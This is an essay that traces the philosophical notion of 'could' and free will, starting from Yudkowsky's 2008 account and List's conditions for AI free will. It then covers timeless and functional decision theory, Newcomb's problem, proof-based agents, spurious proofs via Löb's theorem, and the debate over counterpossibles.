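*Solution to the free will homework problem* describes an algorithm that a local discussion group devised for answering "Could X have happened?" The algorithm looks for a history that branches off from the real one and ends in X. The history must not contradict anything you know, except what you know only because that history didn't happen. The group also assumed that people can't see their own decision procedure. So if you ask whether you could have eaten something else for breakfast, the algorithm finds a history in which the procedure gave a different result, and answers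 yes.

The group had tried only a few examples and noticed a problem with cases where you are sure what you would do. One example is the question "Could you have burned all that money instead of spending it?" You know yourself well enough to rule this out, so by the algorithm it seems you could not have, although most people would say you could. The algorithm would also give different results for Lloyd and his wife on whether he could have ordered another lunch, because she knew what he would order. It captures the sense of "could" that expresses probability.

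A simpler method is to remember the earlier situation and run the planner again from there. Burning the money was on the list of actions then, so the answer is yes, no matter how well you know yourself. This extends the post's account to the past tense fairly naturally, but Lehrer's problem still applies. One reader of the group's solution suggested that the question really means "Could I have done X had I wanted to?", and another replied that this just leads to "Could I have wanted X?"

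Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) explains possibility without relying on anyone's ignorance. List requires a free agent to have goals and beliefs, alternative possibilities, and control over its actions through those mental states. He argues that determinism leaves room for alternatives because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe the rescuer only as frightened and anxious to help. Many arrangements of neurons fit that description, and she may go in given some of them and stay outside given others. Both actions were therefore possible given her state of mind, even though her exact physical state allowed only one, and this is still true after the fire.

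List places the alternatives in the best description of the agent, whereas Yudkowsky places them in the agent's own map. One difficulty for List is that if the agent's state of mind left both actions open, a detail of her neurons, rather than one of her reasons, settled which one she took. That looks like the random deciding that Yudkowsky said would leave people with hardly any control. List also wants to say that an agent could have done otherwise even when reasons settled her choice completely. He says that Martin Luther, who supposedly declared "I can do no other", could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. This comes close to saying that Luther would have recanted if he had wanted to.

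The two accounts also disagree about chess programs. A simple program that compares moves has options in Yudkowsky's sense. List denies that it has free will, because its play can be explained equally well by a rule that maps each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He would attribute free will to an AI system so complex that the only practical way to explain it was in terms of goals and options. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on large language models and concluded that both meet all three of List's conditions.

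*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* rejects this approach, arguing that List's conditions establish only that a system can pursue its goals without supervision. It also warns that developers may escape blame by saying that the system decided. But List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought, so his definition doesn't support that excuse.

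The Tehran philosophers' own test for free will is whether a system can revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which they believe requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. They cite studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. Those studies are evidence about how people use the term, not about whether free will needs consciousness. The demand for revisable goals is more relevant to "could have done otherwise", because it raises the question of whether a machine could have wanted something else, which Lehrer asked about the man with the sweets.

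## How did the idea return in later decision theory?

In August 2009, fourteen months after the post on "could", Yudkowsky published an outline of timeless decision theory (TDT), his theory of how an agent should choose. In the post, he had explained how a planner labels its options but had said little about how it works out what would follow from each one. TDT mainly addresses how to work that out.

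In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky says that the theory was "hidden background" to *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, and that *Thou Art Physics* and *Timeless Control* explained parts of it without mentioning it. He cites *Possibility and Could-ness* more narrowly, for its explanation of why people are confused by the idea that effective choice requires determinism. He also thought that the series and the theory together disposed of the question of free will "without even a tiny trace of confusion". This was too optimistic, because explaining "would" turned out to be harder than explaining "could".

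### Surgery on a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for computing counterfactuals with such graphs, which Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, illustrates with a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sun and the day of the week affect how many people come. To compute whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, you keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to "sunny", ignore the arrow from the season to the weather, and recompute the number of people. Ignoring the arrow is called surgery. It leaves your beliefs about the season unchanged because you set the weather regardless of its cause, whereas learning that Wednesday was sunny would have made you more confident that it was summer.

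An agent can use the same method on its own action, which is roughly what causal decision theory recommends. Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would leave the transparent one behind. She has already left, and you can take both boxes or just the opaque one.

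Surgery on your action cuts it off from its causes, including the state of mind the predictor studied. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, but people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good the news of it would be. Taking one box would be good news about what is in it, and is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The same rule leads to bad choices in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. People who follow it would abstain even if they would enjoy smoking, although abstaining can't remove the lesion.

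Yudkowsky kept the surgery but applied it to a different node. He imagined two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely but haven't done the multiplication. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, you know everything the two have in common, so your remaining uncertainty about one display should be unrelated to your uncertainty about the other. But if you learn that the display on Mars reads 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky inferred that the graph needs an additional node for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

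An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and a good predictor has in effect run it in advance. TDT tells the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

Σ U(o) × P(C = a □→ o | R).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the value of an outcome, C is the output of the agent's own computation, and R is the rest of the universe. The symbol □→ stands for surgery, so the second factor is the probability that o would follow if the agent set the output to a. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output changes both the agent's action and the earlier prediction. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anybody's computation, so the agent smokes.

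Surgery also removes a contradiction described by Gary Drescher, who wrote about choice machines. Suppose an agent can take actions numbered 1 to 7, each worth its own number, and knows that it always takes the best one. After finding that action 7 is worth 7, it reasons that if it chose action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7. Yudkowsky explains in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that cutting the output off from the comparison that produces it blocks this inference.

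Yudkowsky returned to free will in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A deterministic computation has only one output, so every decision the agent imagines, except one, belongs to a world that is logically impossible, and not just contrary to the laws of physics as in 2008. Like the planner of 2008, the agent can imagine all these decisions because it doesn't yet know which one it will make.

Yudkowsky conceded that no observation can settle what would have followed from an action nobody took. He proposed choosing whichever rule for imagining those outcomes brings the agent the best results. That is sensible advice for somebody building an agent, but it doesn't explain what makes "She could have stayed outside" true.

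### Which "would" goes with each "could"?

Salamon approached the problem as a designer who had to decide whether an AI should represent options at all. She defined a could/would/should algorithm as one that has:

- a list of alternatives, primitively labeled as actions it "could" take
- for each alternative, an expected payoff, labeled as what "would" happen if it took that action
- a rule that makes it take the action with the highest payoff.

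The phrase "primitively labeled" closely matches the post's account of primitive actions, although Salamon explicitly credits Yudkowsky with a different idea, that of operating on a computation's output. She also noticed that an algorithm with made-up payoffs would fit the definition. If the agent on the cliff believed that jumping was worth 1,000, it would still have "coulds" and "woulds", and it would jump. So the labels can't explain why such agents do well. The payoffs have to be good ones, and Salamon asked how to compute them without concluding that an action the agent won't take would break the laws of physics.

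She found at least three places where an agent could operate on the graph. Newcomb's problem separates the first from the other two. A prisoner's dilemma separates the second from the third if an agent and its exact copy sit in different rooms and each chooses whether to cooperate. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

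| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its inner workings | Takes one box, because the predictor examined those workings | Defects, because its workings have no physical effect on the copy |
| The output of its computation | Takes one box, because the prediction depends on that output | Cooperates, because the copy runs the same computation |

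The third option earns the most in these cases, but it requires someone to draw the graph. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language. They also considered an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm isn't enough to draw the right graph for that opponent, and nobody had a general rule for how changing one algorithm's output should change another's.

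### A program that knows its own code

Vladimir Slepnev found a way to do without the graph. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), he described a deterministic world as a program, `world()`, which calls another program, `agent()`, and returns a number for how well things went. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor looks like this, where an output of 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both:

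```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent can read the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". When the search ends, it returns the A that goes with the largest U it found. Here it easily proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

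This seems like it shouldn't work, because the agent never returns 2 and a false supposition implies anything. Joseph Knecht made the same complaint about "if I wanted".

Suppose, however, that the search found a proof that `agent()` doesn't return 2. If the length limit left room for one more step, the search would also prove that returning 2 yields a trillion. The agent would then return 2 to get the trillion, which would refute the original proof. That can't happen if arithmetic is consistent, so the search never finds such a proof. One reader wondered why the agent couldn't use this argument itself to conclude that it won't return 2, then realized that the argument assumes arithmetic is consistent, which the agent can't prove from within arithmetic.

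The post explained the feeling of having options partly by the fact that a planner hasn't finished comparing them. Slepnev's agent has its complete source code and unlimited computing time, yet before it acts, it still can't rule out the options it won't take. This improves on the post by answering Knecht's complaint in the hardest case, a program whose code and input are fixed.

Slepnev traced the idea through Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai back to TDT. When a reader described the program as clarifying Yudkowsky's solution to free will, Slepnev agreed that "my post can be seen as a formalization of that", but didn't want to discuss free will. So the idea's descent from the free-will series as a whole is documented, though Slepnev didn't single out the post on "could".

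Slepnev also said that the method covers only an agent's counterfactuals about itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program always outputs "Low", where High would be worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. An outside agent that searches for proofs about this program can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it did, the result would be 3. The agent may then recommend Medium as the best action. The rescuer at the orphanage would have the same trouble the next day. Once she knows that she went in, "if I stayed outside" implies anything, so she can't use this method to work out what would have happened.

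### Five dollars or ten

An agent reasoning about itself can go wrong by relying on statements that are true but misleading. A commenter on Slepnev's post described a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a source the agent trusts provides the statements "if you return 1, you get 1" and "if you return 2, you get 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both statements are true. The first is true because the agent didn't return 1, which makes the "if" part false.

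In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show that an agent can mislead itself in this way by proof alone. Like Yudkowsky, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their paper is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. You'd expect it to find no such proof.

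Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A long enough search finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false supposition implies anything.
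5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own code.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if you can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", you can prove P.
7. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worthless, and the proof is valid because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer doesn't help because the proof contains no mistake to find.

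The example is slightly contrived, because the agent acts on a proof that favours the $5 and treats the $10 as a default. If it searched for short proofs first and took whichever bill they favoured, it would find the obvious proofs and take the $10. But in a world that was harder to predict, the shortest proof could again be spurious. Soares and Fallenstein describe a better repair, in which the agent checks the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome being checked. A proof that the agent won't take some action would then also count as a proof that the action leads to the best outcome, so Slepnev's argument applies again. However, this version needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and it only works where the outcomes are provable.

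If an agent assigns probability zero to an action, computing the probability of an outcome given that action means dividing by zero. Giving the agent some uncertainty about its choice avoids this, but doesn't ensure that it reasons well. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would have to be broken to do so. If that is its only reason for going left, it is reasoning badly.

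The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but doing something once at random can have different results from doing it habitually. For example, an interviewer who can read an applicant's source code might hire a guard who would steal once by chance, but not one who would steal routinely.

*Embedded Agency* also directly challenges the post's approach, which places options in the agent's map. Demski and Garrabrant consider a similar reply, that counterfactuals are "subjective, invented by the agent", and answer that it doesn't dissolve the mystery. Intelligent agents do make decisions somehow, as people do when they take the $10 without trouble, and we can't yet describe how. The paper builds on TDT, since it draws on Dai's work and on Yudkowsky and Soares, but it has only a resemblance to the 2008 post's planner.

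They are right that "it's in the map" is incomplete. The agent that takes the $5 has both bills on its map, but it lacks a good way to work out what taking each one would lead to.

### Supposing the impossible

Philosophers call a counterfactual with a logically impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. For example, a counterfactual that begins "If this program had returned 2" is a counterpossible when the program's code and input determine that it returns 1. Some counterpossibles are easy to understand. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, we can imagine how Internet security would fail if P = NP, which would make many hard computing problems easy, and it seems we could still imagine this after somebody had proved that P = NP is false. But formal logic can't distinguish a sensible consequence of a falsehood from a silly one, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method suitable for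 decisions. In the longer version of their paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they also ask which actions a deterministic procedure "could have taken", but they set that question aside and assume the list is given.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, needs counterpossibles throughout. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and asked for major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate what would be true if a function returned something it doesn't return.

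Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing that it recommended taking both boxes would imply any statement at all, including both that the opaque box was empty and that it held a million dollars. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, because it would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

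This is essentially Knecht's comparison with 1 = 2, though Schwarz doesn't mention the 2008 thread. It is a serious objection to FDT as a finished theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares list the problem as open. It doesn't show that taking both boxes is right, though Schwarz believes that on other grounds. Causal decision theory has a milder version of the problem. Schwarz generally accepts that theory, but in *Why would you do that?* he worries about exactly how to spell out "if you were to choose A".

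More recent work still treats the problem as one about counterfactuals. In *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek leaves out the causal graph and formulates FDT directly in terms of what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave different outputs.

Schwarz suggested that the agent should instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is possible. Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on decision theory at MIRI, proposed two ways of avoiding impossible worlds, one of which resembles Schwarz's. Taylor imagines a robot that reads its own source code, does X, and later runs the code and finds that it always outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have done Y, which raises the question of whether it must now believe in a world where the same code outputs Y.

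Taylor's first proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot could usefully ask what each action would imply because it didn't know what it would do, but once it knows, this is no longer useful. The proposal is close to Yudkowsky's view that "could" belongs to a mind that is still deciding, and to Slepnev's program. However, it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choices, since the two know different things, and it leaves the agent open to spurious proofs.

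On the second proposal, if the robot had done Y, it would have had different code. Its programmers would have written something else, so the past would have been different too. This is logically possible. An incompatibilist would recognise this change in the past from van Inwagen's argument about the judge. Taylor accepts that the past would have been different and uses this to explain what the counterfactual means.

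One critic replied that such a world might differ from ours in ways unrelated to the choice. Suppose a robot has faced the same two paths many times, and the left one has always paid $10. A robot whose code would make it take the right-hand path after all that experience probably comes from a very unusual world, where that path might pay $100. If our robot used that world to predict the result of going right, it would go right and get $5. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine the code of a perfect optimizer choosing the worse path, but agreed that the proposal was not yet a worked-out theory.
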